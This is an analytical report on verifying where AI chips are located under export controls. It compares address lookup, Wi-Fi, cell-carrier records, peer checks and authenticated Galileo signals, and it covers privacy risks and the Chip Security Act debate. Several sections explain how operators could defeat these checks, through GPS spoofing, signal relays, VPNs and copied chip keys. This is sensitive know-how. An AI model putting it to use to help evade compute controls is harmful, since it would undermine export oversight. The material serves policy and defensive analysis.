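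Satellite connections create the same problem in remote places. Many French customers of Starlink join the public internet in Germany, Italy or Britain. According to APNIC Labs, Starlink's geofeed appears to give the location each customer stated in the contract, even if the terminal has since moved.

Addresses are also sold and leased, which can make them harder to locate. Iyengar and colleagues report that when a company in Asia sells a block to one in Europe, some databases keep placing it in Asia for weeks or months. Gasser and Beverly describe a geofeed from Larus, a leasing company, that spreads 6,747 blocks over 114 countries, though nearly all the blocks come from the African registry's address space. And when a database has only the country for an address, it may give the country's geographical centre, which is how a farm in Kansas came to be listed as the location of millions of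 addresses.

Registries, network operators and database companies already run the infrastructure for address lookup, so a verifier only needs to buy a subscription. The method works wherever a chip can reach the internet, including inside a data centre. However, Marques and Gasser found that MaxMind had no entry for about 7% of the IPv6 addresses they checked.

Internet providers hold better evidence than the public databases because they usually know which building a customer's line runs to. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues suggest that chip users could name their provider and that providers could supply details of their networks. They regard this data, commercial databases and traces of the routes messages take as a cross-check on timing, but not as sufficient on their own.

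Engineers disagree about how far to rely on the method. APNIC Labs considers it tolerable for complying with national rules, because it is cheap, always available and usually right about the country. Some workshop participants thought it was becoming less useful for compliance, because it makes errors and people can easily get around it.

### Wi-Fi access points

A Wi-Fi access point broadcasts its identifier about ten times a second. A device can record the identifiers it receives and the strength of each signal without joining any network. It then sends the list to a positioning service, which looks up where each access point is. Companies such as Google and Apple built their maps of access points largely from phones, which report nearby access points along with a GPS position.

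The simplest services take an average of the access points' positions, giving more weight to the stronger signals. A more exact method estimates a distance from each signal. If *P*₁ is the strength in dBm at a distance of 1 m, the strength *P* at *d* metres is roughly

*P* = *P*₁ − 10*n* log₁₀ *d*

The number *n* describes how quickly the signal fades. It is 2 in empty space and often about 3 inside a cluttered building.

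Suppose *P*₁ is −30 dBm, *n* is 3, and a server picks up signals from three access points. A is at one corner of a floor, B is 40 m east of it, and C is 40 m north of it. The server receives A's signal at −64.5 dBm and the other two at −75 dBm. The formula places the server about 14 m from A and 32 m from both B and C. The only point that fits all three distances is 10 m east and 10 m north of A.

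Suppose a metal rack stands between the server and B and weakens that signal by 10 dB. The formula then converts −85 dBm to 68 m, more than twice the true distance. The three circles no longer meet at a point, and a simple solution of the equations shifts the server's estimated position about 46 m west. Services reduce such errors by using more access points, or by comparing the whole list with readings phones have taken at known locations.

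In built-up areas, Wi-Fi positions are typically accurate to within a few tens of metres. That would be enough to tell one data centre from the next, and is more precise than most of the range IAPS gives. Wi-Fi positioning also needs an up-to-date map of router locations. If a company takes its router to a new office, the service may still place it at the old address. In Semiconductor Engineering, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys warned that somebody would have to map all the fixed transmitters and keep the map current, at considerable cost.

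AI servers rarely have Wi-Fi radios, so a manufacturer would have to add one with an antenna. The building would also weaken signals from outside. By the formula above, the signal from a router 30 m away would reach the server at about −74 dBm through ordinary clutter. If the outer wall and the metal rack together removed another 40 dB, it would arrive at −114 dBm, below the roughly −90 dBm that Wi-Fi receivers usually need. The server would therefore detect only access points inside the data hall, which the operator controls and passing phones may never have mapped. At a remote site, even an outdoor antenna would find no neighbours' routers.

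### Mobile phone masts

A mobile network divides its territory into cells, and a mast often serves three of them, each covering a third of the area around it. The cell handling a device's connection is its serving cell. Every cell broadcasts an identifier that includes a country code, such as 502 for Malaysia or 460 for China, so the identifier alone usually identifies the country. Looking up the mast then narrows the position to one cell, which may be a few hundred metres across in a city centre and more than 10 km in the countryside.

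Two further measurements can narrow down the location. One is the signal strength of neighbouring cells, which roughly indicates their distance, as with Wi-Fi. The other is timing advance. Devices at different distances must transmit at slightly different moments for their signals to reach the mast in step, so the mast signals how early each one should start. In 4G networks this instruction comes in steps of 0.52 microseconds. Each step covers the journey out and back, so it corresponds to a distance of about 78 m. Timing advance is a delay measurement, but the network makes it anyway to keep the radio link working, and it is useful only together with the mast's position.

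If the instruction is 20 steps, the device is about 1.56 km from the mast. In a cell covering a third of the compass, the device could be anywhere in a curved strip about 78 m wide and 3.3 km long. Signal strengths from other masts are needed to narrow down its position along the strip. In a city with many masts, the error can fall within IAPS's range of 50 to 500 m. With a single rural mast, it can be several kilometres, which would still be small enough to show that a device almost anywhere in Malaysia is not in China.

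A mobile device's IP address would be a much poorer guide to its location than the cell it is connected to. Nabi and colleagues found a median error of about 200 km when locating devices on mobile networks by IP address. A verifier that receives a chip's reports over a mobile connection should therefore ask which cell the chip is connected to and not rely on its IP address.

The verifier can learn the cell in two ways. In the first, the device reports it. A modem reads the identifiers of nearby cells and passes them to the chip, which signs them and sends them to the verifier. Public and commercial lists give the positions of many masts, so the carrier doesn't have to take part. But the verifier has to rely on equipment the operator controls to pass on the identifiers it actually received.

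The verifier could instead ask the carrier for location records. A mobile network has to track roughly where a device is to deliver data to it, and carriers keep records of which cell served which SIM card. This evidence comes from the carrier's equipment and doesn't pass through the operator's. However, it shows where the SIM card was, so the verifier still needs evidence linking the card to the AI chip. A Malaysian carrier also has no general duty to give its records to BIS, so the verifier would need a contract, the customer's consent or a legal order.

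A simpler version uses roaming. When a SIM card connects to a foreign network, that network has to identify itself to the card's home carrier. A verifier could issue SIM cards from a carrier it trusts and learn from that carrier alone whether each card was on a Malaysian or a Chinese network. This would show only which country the card was in, but most export licences require no more.

Carriers run the masts, but the server or the building would need a modem, a SIM card and an antenna. Mobile signals are far stronger than those from GPS satellites, but one that reaches the outside of a data centre at −80 dBm would fall to −120 dBm after losing 40 dB to the roof and rack, which is near the limit of what a modem can use. Some buildings have small indoor cells that provide coverage inside. An antenna on an outside wall would also work, but the record would then locate the antenna rather than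 the server, as it does with a GPS receiver on the roof. The method does not work at remote sites beyond the reach of any mast.

### Machines that check on one another

A looser check needs no maps. Mark Tehranipoor, a computer engineer at the University of Florida, described to Semiconductor Engineering a scheme in which systems sold together regularly contact their neighbours. To make the replies trustworthy, each machine could store the other machines' public keys at installation. It would then send the others unpredictable numbers, check the signatures on their replies, and report which machines had answered. If 20 servers out of 200 were moved to China and stopped replying, reports from the remaining 180 would reveal the loss.

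A signed reply can travel over the internet, so the check needs a time limit to show that a machine is nearby. Johor is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, so a message through optical fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds to go there and back, while a round trip within a building normally takes less than a millisecond. If replies had to arrive within one millisecond, the machines would have to be within about 100 km of one another.

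O'Gara and colleagues discuss a stricter arrangement called a fixed set, mainly as a way to limit the size of AI training clusters. The manufacturer assembles chips into a group and allows them fast connections only to one another. A chip taken out of the group couldn't join another cluster at full speed, so it would be worth less to a smuggler. Maintenance complicates this arrangement because chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to replace them. If 1% of 1,000 servers broke down and stopped responding each month, the verifier would have to establish that those ten servers were broken and had not been smuggled.

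Neither version shows where the group is, but an inspector who checked one machine would learn roughly where the others were. The operator's own network carries the messages, so coverage inside a data centre is complete, and a remote site is no harder to cover than one in a city. But the manufacturer or server builder has to record each group's members, and somebody has to update the record after every repair.

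### One server in Johor

Suppose a company installs 200 servers in a data centre in Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait from Singapore. It leases a block of 256 addresses from a firm headquartered in Hong Kong and publishes a geofeed that correctly lists the block in Johor Bahru. The servers' traffic joins the public internet at a gateway in Singapore. The table shows what each kind of evidence would indicate about the location of one of the servers.

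| Evidence | Likely report |
|---|---|
| Registry record | Hong Kong |
| Commercial database | Johor Bahru, Singapore or Hong Kong |
| Wi-Fi | Nothing, unless the server has a radio and there are mapped access points in range |
| Cell reported by the device | One cell in Johor Bahru, if the building has a modem, or possibly a cell in Singapore |
| Cell recorded by the carrier | The same cell, or only "Malaysia" from the home carrier of a roaming SIM card |
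| Check among the machines | All 200 servers are together, at an unknown place |

The databases could list different locations even if each was compiled carefully. One based on the registry would list Hong Kong, one based on the geofeed would list Johor Bahru, and one based on the timing of replies from the gateway would list Singapore. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the registry record alone would make an honest company look like a smuggler. Singapore would be less alarming, but it could still suggest a violation if the licence named only Malaysia.

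The cell the modem connects to is the best evidence here, though a modem in parts of Johor Bahru may occasionally connect to a mast in Singapore. A few weeks of records would probably show mostly Malaysian cells, which would establish that the modem was in Malaysia. They would establish the same for the server if the verifier could be sure that both were in the same building.

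## How well do the two methods, alone or together, resist an operator who misreports location?

Most research on false satellite signals assumes that an outsider is trying to mislead a user who wants to know the receiver's true location. With an AI chip, the operator holding the receiver may want it to report a false location. The operator controls the antenna, the cable, the room and the network connection, and may have months to work on them. A defence that protects an honest user from an outsider can fail against such an operator.

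The known attacks are cheap. IAPS cites demonstrations that cost about $200 against GPS and less than $120 against a topology-based method. The GPS figure comes from *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which studied road navigation rather than servers. Both figures are for deceiving ordinary devices. Deceiving a receiver with its own key and a tamper-proof case would cost more, but even $20,000, a hundred times the GPS figure, is small compared with the price of an eight-chip AI server, which can exceed $200,000.

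IAPS concludes that both methods are probably secure enough against operators who are very worried about getting caught, but not against those with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat.

### Six links between a chip and a place

A verifier can rely on a location report only if six things are true:

1. The signal comes from the satellite, mast or network it appears to come from.
2. The signal is fresh and local, so nobody recorded it earlier or relayed it from elsewhere.
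3. The sensor that picked it up is beside the chip.
4. Nobody changed the report on its way to the verifier.
5. The chip's secret key is still secret, so the answer comes from that chip and not from a copy.
6. The reference data that turn the signal into a place are correct.

The table compares the methods on each link. It separates the topology-based procedures because they fail in different places.

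| Link | Satellite position | Internet address | Wi-Fi or cells reported by the device | Carrier's own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic signal | No for ordinary civilian GPS, partly for Galileo | Yes, since whoever replies can receive messages at that address | No, since anyone can broadcast an identifier | Yes, since the SIM card proves its identity to the network |
| Fresh and local | Unproven | Unproven, since traffic may pass through a relay | Unproven | Mostly, since the radio link has a limited range |
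| Sensor beside the chip | Unproven | Unproven, since the address may belong to a gateway | Unproven | Unproven |
| Unaltered report | Only if the receiver signs it | Yes, since the verifier sees the address itself | Only if the modem or radio signs it | Yes, if the carrier sends it directly |
| Safe key | Depends on the chip | Depends on the chip | Depends on the chip | Depends on the chip |
| Sound reference data | Yes, since many independent observers track the satellites | Weak, since address holders supply some of the entries | Varies with the age of the map | Yes, since the carrier knows where its masts are |

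An operator needs to break only one link in the verification chain. Most available defences improve the signal's authenticity, so the operator can attack a different link.

### A receiver that looks for the real signal

An ordinary GPS receiver locks on to the strongest copy of each satellite's signal and ignores weaker ones. *SPREE* (Ranganathan, Ólafsdóttir and Capkun, 2016) presents a receiver that also tracks the weaker copies. If someone transmits a stronger false signal, the genuine one is usually still present, and the receiver detects two copies that arrive at different times.

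Reflections off buildings also produce second copies, but these usually arrive within 300 to 400 nanoseconds of the direct signal. SPREE therefore raises an alarm only if the gap exceeds 500 nanoseconds. An attacker who stays below this limit can change the measured distance to each satellite by up to 150 m. The satellites' positions can magnify such errors, so the researchers calculated the worst-case location error for 73 observed arrangements of four satellites. It averaged 455 m, about three times the distance error, and was under 1 km for most arrangements. The larger errors came from arrangements that included satellites very low in the sky, and a receiver can ignore those satellites.

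The researchers also tested SPREE on a public set of recorded attacks. It raised an alarm on every recording with false signals, and on none of the clean ones or the signals they had recorded while driving more than 200 km. *Spotr* (2020), a paper on detecting false GPS signals, accepts the 1 km limit but notes that it is difficult to tell a false signal from a reflection. SPREE's designers concede that the receiver can't yet tell which of the two copies is genuine. This would matter to a ship, which needs a correct position, but a verifier needs only the alarm.

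SPREE uses only one antenna, so the lack of space for several on AI chips is less of an obstacle. Its designers say a modern receiver needs only a firmware update to use it. Its main weakness for chip verification is that it assumes genuine signals still reach the antenna. An outsider would find it very hard to block these signals, but an operator can put the receiver where it has no view of the sky. The 1 km limit then no longer applies, and the false position can be anywhere. SPREE therefore makes the signal more trustworthy only while someone other than the operator guarantees the antenna's surroundings.

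### Signed and encrypted satellite signals

Cryptography can make a satellite signal hard to forge even when there is no genuine signal to compare it with. Galileo is adding this protection in two stages.

The first stage protects the navigation message, which contains the satellites' orbits and the time. Galileo broadcasts a cryptographic tag with the message and releases the key for checking the tag a little later, when it is too late to use the key for a forgery. This service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), has been operational since 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Compatible receivers, including some for timing, are already on sale.

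OSNMA doesn't authenticate the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance, so a forger could copy a genuine message and change when it arrives. In *Beyond OSNMA* (2026), Ignacio Fernandez-Hernandez of the European Commission says OSNMA makes such replays harder if the receiver checks the unpredictable parts of the signal. A chip regulator would therefore need to specify how the receiver checks the signal, not just that it supports OSNMA.

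European lorries are a close parallel to AI chips because the haulage company holds the device that checks whether it is following the rules. Since December 2025, every newly registered lorry and bus in the EU has had to carry a tachograph (a device that records driving time) with OSNMA. Approved workshops also seal tachographs and inspect them regularly, so the EU doesn't rely on the satellite signal alone. A receiver in a data centre would need similar checks to establish that it is still attached to the right machine.

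The second stage, the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), protects the distance measurement. Galileo encrypts the pattern of pulses on one of its signals, so outsiders can't predict it. The receiver works as follows:

1. It downloads short pieces of the pattern in advance, locked with a key that Galileo has not yet released.
2. It records a few tens of milliseconds of the satellite signal.
3. It waits for Galileo to broadcast the key, then unlocks the pieces.
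4. It searches for them in the recording. A match shows that the recording contains the genuine pattern and gives a distance to the satellite.

The receiver never has to store a secret, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025). A smuggler who owns the receiver therefore can't steal a satellite key from it.

SAS is not yet in service. On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*. The Norwegian test took place at an event where the authorities deliberately transmit false signals. Validation is due in 2027, and Fernandez-Hernandez expected the initial service to begin early that year. The service will be free and available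 worldwide.

The US military's GPS signal and Galileo's restricted service for governments also use secret patterns. Both need secret keys in the receiver, so a government would have to put those keys in equipment that it suspects may end up in China. SAS would provide much of the same protection without that risk.

### Why a genuine signal can still give the wrong place

None of these systems stops somebody from picking up genuine signals in one place and relaying them to another. *On the Limits of Cross-Authentication Checks for GNSS Signals* (2023) assumes that an attacker can't forge a signal with a secret pattern but can still relay it. Relayed signals pass every authenticity check because they are genuine. The relay delays every satellite's signal equally, as a long antenna cable does, so the receiver calculates the position of the antenna that picked up the signals.

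An accurate clock would help a receiver detect signals relayed from a distant antenna. If an antenna in Johor Bahru feeds a receiver in Shenzhen, 2,600 km away, over optical fibre, the signals arrive at least 13 milliseconds late. A receiver whose clock is already accurate to within a few milliseconds can detect this delay. Ranganathan and colleagues say an ordinary watch crystal is off by about 10 parts per million, so it would drift by 13 milliseconds in about 22 minutes. They also mention oscillators that cost under $10 and have errors of 1 to 100 parts per billion. At 100 parts per billion, the same drift would take about 36 hours.

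Someone must then reset the clock from a source the operator can't delay. Over a network, this requires a timed exchange with a trusted server, so the defence relies partly on delay-based evidence.

Having the verifier do the calculation would also help, because it wouldn't have to trust the receiver's arithmetic. With SAS, the chip could sign the raw recording and send it before Galileo released the key, so the verifier would know that nobody had used the key to make the recording. But even a one-second deadline would give the signal time to travel 200,000 km through fibre, so a recent recording could still come from an antenna almost anywhere.

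The most direct remedy is to seal the antenna, receiver and chip into one unit, with a key in the receiver. This would connect the sensor to the chip and protect the report, but it conflicts with the antenna's need for a clear view of the sky. If the antenna is on the roof, an inspector has to check the seal and the cable.

### Cell records that bypass the operator

The operator can also send internet traffic through a machine in another country, using a proxy or a virtual private network (VPN). *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes address-based location as easy to spoof this way. Some websites block known proxies, but this doesn't stop everyone. A signed geofeed wouldn't help, because the location it lists for the proxy or VPN server's address is correct.

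A mobile carrier's record is a stronger form of topology-based evidence because the signal is authentic, the operator can't edit the report, and the carrier maintains the map of masts. Some carriers already sell location checks for purposes such as fraud prevention. The client submits a phone number and a circle on a map, and the carrier replies whether the phone is inside the circle.

The record is still only as trustworthy as the carrier's systems and staff. IAPS warns that two signalling protocols used between mobile networks, SS7 and Diameter, have long histories of abuse. A verifier that relies on roaming messages to learn which country a SIM card is in would be vulnerable to the same abuse. Getting the record directly from the local carrier over a secure connection would be better.

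It is harder to show that the chip is near the modem. A verifier could send an unpredictable number to the modem through the mobile network and ask the chip to sign it and return it over the internet. A quick reply would show that the two are in contact. But mobile delays vary, and if the verifier had to allow an extra 50 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 5,000 km from the modem, nearly twice the distance from Johor to Shenzhen. A modem and SIM card built permanently into the server would be better evidence, as long as an inspector could tell if somebody had removed them.

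### Is topology-based evidence easier to manipulate unnoticed?

One argument in the debate over the Chip Security Act is that an operator can manipulate topology-based methods more subtly than satellite positioning. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment by Gill, Ganjali and colleagues in *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010). But they compared two ways of measuring delay, and did not test satellite receivers, address databases or radio transmitters.

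One system used only the round-trip times between a target and a set of landmarks. The other, called topology-aware, also mapped the routers between them. The researchers took real measurements from a network of research computers and simulated attempts to make each computer appear somewhere else.

Against the simpler system, false delays increased the area in which the target might be. Rejecting any result with an area over 1,000,000 square kilometres caught 64% of attempts by an attacker who knew roughly how the system converted delay to distance. It caught 83% when the attacker knew the conversion exactly, because that attack added more delay. The filter missed 74% of moves of less than 1,000 km.

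The attack on the topology-aware system cut the median area of its location estimates from about 102,000 square kilometres to about 50,000, so the false results looked more precise than the true ones. Half the attempts to fake the location of a North American computer produced an estimate within 680 km of the place the attacker chose. When the system also used router names as clues, half came within 50 km. The attacker had to control a large network with entry points in several cities, as a cloud company does, and the false routes often contained detours that a verifier could look for.

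The experiment therefore shows that extra evidence from the operator can make a system easier to deceive, but not that address lookup or cell records are worse than GPS.

Gill and colleagues comment on address databases only in passing. They note that proxies can easily make the databases return the wrong location, and that there is no authentication for the location records some address owners publish in the domain name system. This gives the argument some support. An address lookup through a relay in Singapore returns an ordinary Singapore address, and nothing in the result looks wrong. A satellite receiver that passes on its raw measurements at least gives the verifier signal strengths, clock jumps and disagreements between satellites to examine. These may reveal a careless forgery, but they may not reveal a relayed signal.

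The argument is plausible when address lookup is compared with a satellite receiver that reports its raw measurements. It is much weaker for carrier records, which an operator can't simply rewrite. A proper comparison would have the same team try to deceive all three.

### Protecting the chip's identity

Every version of both methods relies on the chip's key. If an operator copies the key into another machine, that machine can sit in a legitimate data centre and report its own position accurately while the chip runs elsewhere. Authentic satellite signals and accurate cell records would then lead a verifier to conclude wrongly that the chip is in that data centre.

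Current chips may not protect their keys well enough for this use. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia's confidential computing features, which hold the key, weren't designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They argue that laboratory equipment could extract the key. According to TechInformed, Nvidia built its own optional location software on the same features.

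Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a stored number. Their test makes the processor's many units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. Before the sale, the verifier runs the test with many random starting numbers and records the resulting fingerprints. Later it sends the operator one of these numbers and compares the fingerprint it gets back with its record. It uses each number only once, so the operator can't reuse an old answer.

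The experiment used 24 Nvidia H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, for 480 runs in total. Eight of every ten runs served as the record and the other two as the test. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%), and the better of two runs matched it every time (98.5% to 100%).

The result is promising, but 24 chips make only 276 pairs, too few to show how often two chips among a million would look alike. Tee and Happel still need to show that fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, and that an operator can't simulate a chip or predict its responses. They suggest developing many different tests, so that breaking one wouldn't be enough to fool the verifier.

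Fingerprints would also suit some location methods better than others. Asset-reported geolocation would still need a key to sign new information, such as today's coordinates. A fingerprint can't show that the coordinates came from the same chip, because it can only be checked against an answer the verifier already has. Delay-based geolocation uses the reply itself as evidence, but each fingerprint run takes about 2.9 seconds. A variation of just 1%, or 29 milliseconds, would obscure the round-trip time between Johor and Shenzhen.

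*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also tries to identify chips without the manufacturer's key. In one run, it combined this identification method with timing from 169 measuring devices and placed a server with Nvidia B200 chips within 44 km of its claimed data centre. It correctly rejected all 11 decoy sites. This single result comes from a cloud server and does not test the approach against an operator trying to deceive it.

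### What a single report is worth

A report from a banned country is much stronger evidence of a chip's location than a report from a permitted country. An operator with a diverted chip has a reason to make it appear in a permitted country, but an honest operator has no reason to make a chip appear in a banned one.

Bayes' rule shows how much a report changes the odds that a chip has been diverted. It multiplies the odds before the report by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that report from a diverted chip divided by its probability from one that has not been diverted. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

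Suppose 500 of 10,000 chips are in a banned country, so the probability that a given chip has been diverted is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Operators successfully fake a permitted location for 80% of the diverted chips, and the other 20% report their true location. Chips that are in permitted countries appear in a banned country by mistake 0.1% of the time.

- For a report from a banned country, the ratio is 0.2/0.001 = 200. The odds become 200 to 19, a 91% chance of diversion.
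- For a report from a permitted country, the ratio is 0.8/0.999 = 0.80. The odds become 0.80 to 19, a 4.0% chance.

The first report turns a vague suspicion into a strong case for an inspection. The second barely changes anything.

Accuracy matters most for reports from banned countries. If the method were an address lookup that wrongly placed 1% of undiverted chips in a banned country, the chance that a chip reported in a banned country had been diverted would fall from 91% to 51%. For a chip reported in a permitted country, the chance would stay at about 4%.

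The results also depend on how many smugglers bother to fake their location. The next table returns to the 0.1% error rate.

| Diverted chips with a successfully faked location | Chance of diversion after a banned-country report | Chance of diversion after a permitted-country report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 0% |
| 50% | 96% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 91% | 4.0% |
| 99% | 34% | 5.0% |

A report from a permitted country clears the chip if no operators misreport location, but if nearly all of them do, it leaves the original 5% chance that the chip was diverted almost unchanged. In that case, even a report from a banned country is more likely to be an error than a real diversion, because only five diverted chips still report their true location, while nine or ten chips that were not diverted are placed in a banned country by mistake.

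A method could therefore work well in its first months and then become less effective as smugglers learn about it. The verifier might see fewer reports from banned countries and conclude that diversion had fallen, when smugglers had only become better at faking the chips' locations.

### When both methods agree

Using both methods seems safer, since an operator has to deceive two systems. How much safer depends on whether success against one makes success against the other more likely. If *A* and *B* are the events that a diverted chip passes the first and second check, then

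P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

Suppose a diverted chip passes each check 80% of the time. If the checks are independent, it passes both 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If one operator controls the inputs to both checks, and anyone who can fake one input can fake the other, then a chip that passes one check always passes the other, and the diverted chip still passes both 80% of the time.

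The table applies this to the same 10,000 chips. The verifier investigates any chip that either method places in a banned country. Satellite positions and carrier records wrongly place 0.1% of honest chips there, and address lookup wrongly places 1% there. In the last row, only 10% of the diverted chips that pass the satellite check also pass the carrier check.

| Evidence | Diverted chips caught, out of 500 | Honest chips flagged, out of 9,500 | Chance that a chip with no flag is diverted |
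|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position alone | 100 | 10 | 4.0% |
| With address lookup, fully dependent | 100 | 104 | 4.1% |
| With address lookup, independent | 180 | 104 | 3.3% |
| With a carrier record that is harder to fake | 460 | 19 | 0.4% |

In the fully dependent case, adding address lookup catches no more smugglers but flags about 95 more honest chips. A chip whose two results agree is also very slightly more likely to be smuggled than one judged on its satellite report alone, because honest chips sometimes produce conflicting results and a careful smuggler's chips never do.

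Satellite positions and address lookup are probably closer to the dependent case. The operator controls both the antenna and the internet connection, and a company that fakes one has an obvious reason to fake the other. Faking each still takes different skills, so some operators will forget one or get it wrong, and adding a second method helps most against them.

A carrier record adds more because the operator doesn't control most of the evidence. But the 10% in the last row assumes that the verifier can tie the modem to the chip. If the operator leaves the modem and the satellite receiver in Johor and uses a copied key or a relay to let the chip answer from Shenzhen, both sensors will correctly report Johor, as would a third sensor in the same building. P(*B* given *A*) is then close to 1 again.

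## What security and privacy risks would each method bring to honest chip owners?

Equipment meant to catch smugglers could also harm honest owners by giving attackers a new way into their servers or revealing the servers' location to outsiders. The risk depends on whether the method needs a radio, where the radio is installed and who receives the results.

### What each method adds to the machine

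A satellite receiver adds an antenna, a small processor and firmware that interprets whatever the antenna picks up, so a false signal can disrupt the receiver as well as fake its position. For example, the navigation message contains numbers describing each satellite's orbit. If the firmware divides by one of them without checking for zero, a forged message could crash the receiver. Ranganathan and colleagues warn that some attacks can damage receivers permanently. But a satellite receiver can't transmit, so an intruder couldn't use its antenna to send out stolen data.

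A mobile modem is riskier because it transmits as well as receives. It runs complex software and has to process some messages before the mast has proved its identity, so someone with a false mast nearby can try to exploit a flaw. The modem also gives the server a second connection to the outside world. An intruder who already controls the server could use it to send data out, even if the company routes all its other traffic through a monitored firewall. At 50 megabits per second, copying a terabyte would take just under two days. A SIM card restricted to short location messages would largely prevent such copying. A Wi-Fi radio that only receives is safer than a modem, though its firmware also has to process messages from unknown devices.

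Looking up an internet address requires no radio, only software that sends the verifier a signed reply. The radio methods need similar software to report their results. The software is safer if it makes outgoing connections on a schedule, because the firewall can then keep blocking incoming ones. An air-gapped data centre, which has no internet connection, would have to give up some of its isolation to report this way.

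Where the new parts are installed determines how far a break-in could spread. A receiver built into the AI chip might share memory with the circuits that process customers' data, and the owner couldn't remove it. A plug-in card is easier to remove, but many cards can read the server's main memory directly unless the server restricts them. A separate box whose link carries only signed position reports is safest for the owner, but it provides weaker evidence of where the chip is.

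Software flaws are easier to fix than circuit flaws, which may last as long as the chip. But updates also carry a risk, because an attacker who stole the manufacturer's signing key could send malicious software to every chip that accepts its updates. Owners already face this risk with ordinary drivers and firmware, so location software would add to it only slightly.

An outsider could also frame an honest owner by forging satellite signals so that a receiver in Penang reports a position in China. Defences against forged signals work much better in this case than against a smuggler, because an honest owner wants the antenna to have a clear view of the sky and will investigate an alarm. The harm is limited if a false report leads only to an inspection, but if it could switch off the chips, anyone able to forge the signal could shut down a data centre.

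### What a report reveals, and to whom

The methods differ in who learns about the owner as well as in how much they learn.

| Method | Who receives information | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | The verifier | The antenna's position, often to within a few metres |
| Internet address | The verifier, and the database company if the verifier looks up each address online | The network in use, an approximate location and an address to attack |
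| Wi-Fi | The positioning company and the verifier | Which access points are nearby, and so usually which building the server is in |
| Cell reported by the device | The verifier and the mobile network | The cell the modem is using |
| Carrier's own record | The carrier and the verifier | The SIM card's account holder, and which cells it used and when |

Wi-Fi positioning can also expose the data centre's own network, because Apple publicly shares the precise locations of access points that its devices detect, according to Krebs on Security (2024). If an employee's phone detects an access point in a data hall, anyone who knows the access point's identifier may later be able to find the building. A server that only listens for Wi-Fi signals wouldn't create this problem. It could also download a map of the region's access points and calculate its own position, without sending the positioning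 company a list of nearby networks.

Carrier records involve another company and possibly another government. A Malaysian carrier may have to give its records to the Malaysian authorities, and a roaming SIM card would also create records at its home carrier. An owner willing to share a location with BIS might object to sharing it with the company or the government.

The verifier may learn little from an exact position, since export and delivery documents often give the site's address. Large AI data centres are also hard to hide, because they need planning permission and large power connections. The number of chips running at each site, and when they arrive or leave, is more sensitive. Daily reports from 10,000 chips would show how quickly a company was expanding, and a breach at the verifier could expose every owner's data at once.

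*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run a verification system based on timing, to avoid conflicts of interest. The same arrangement could keep satellite or carrier data away from the chip's manufacturer, though the third party would become a target for hackers.

### Reporting only a country, or only yes or no

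A less detailed location report reduces the owner's exposure. For example, Nvidia's fleet-management software can indicate which country a chip is in without using GPS, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. An even simpler report would show only whether the chip is inside its authorised area.

If the verifier receives exact coordinates and keeps only the country, the owner has to trust it to delete the rest. The owner has more privacy if the receiver does the calculation and sends only the country, because the verifier never has the coordinates. But the verifier then can't examine the raw satellite measurements for signs of forgery, which makes it easier for smugglers to fake a location.

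A yes-or-no answer can also be more useful near a border than a rounded position. If reports gave positions only to within 100 km, a report from a chip in Gdansk couldn't rule out Russia's Kaliningrad region, whose border is less than 100 km away. A receiver accurate to 100 m could compare its position with the border and report only "yes". The verifier would learn whether the chip was in the permitted country, but not where in that country it was.

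This works only if the area is fixed in advance, because a verifier that could choose a new area for each question could halve the possible territory every time. Malaysia covers about 330,000 square kilometres, so 19 questions would narrow a chip's location there to less than one square kilometre.

Coarse reports also miss suspicious moves within a country. If somebody moved servers from a licensed data centre in Johor to a warehouse at a Malaysian port, the report would still read "Malaysia". The first sign of trouble might be that the chips stopped reporting, and an inspector wouldn't know which warehouse to visit.

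Cryptography could recover some of this information. The receiver could calculate a short code from its exact coordinates and a random number, then send the code with its yes-or-no answer. If the code were calculated from the coordinates alone, the verifier could discover the location by trying every point in Malaysia. The owner would keep the coordinates and the random number and hand over both if the verifier later opened an investigation. The verifier could then recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had changed them. The scheme protects an honest owner's privacy, but if an owner refused to hand them over, the verifier would have only the original answer.

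### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

Critics of the Chip Security Act argue that it would make chips less secure. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that beacons, GPS parts and "call home" features would expose chips to manipulation and targeted attacks. He also fears that the reports would form a global record that would do more to reveal sensitive locations than to protect them. *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, extends the concern to the systems that the chips power, including those of US allies.

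The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, supports the bill. Its publication *The Chip Security Act* responds that companies could comply with a software update that times a chip's replies to locate it to within about 50 miles. The owner would control the software, which would use existing secure channels and couldn't read customers' data or affect the chip's performance. Manufacturers would receive the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Air-gapped sites could use on-site audits instead.

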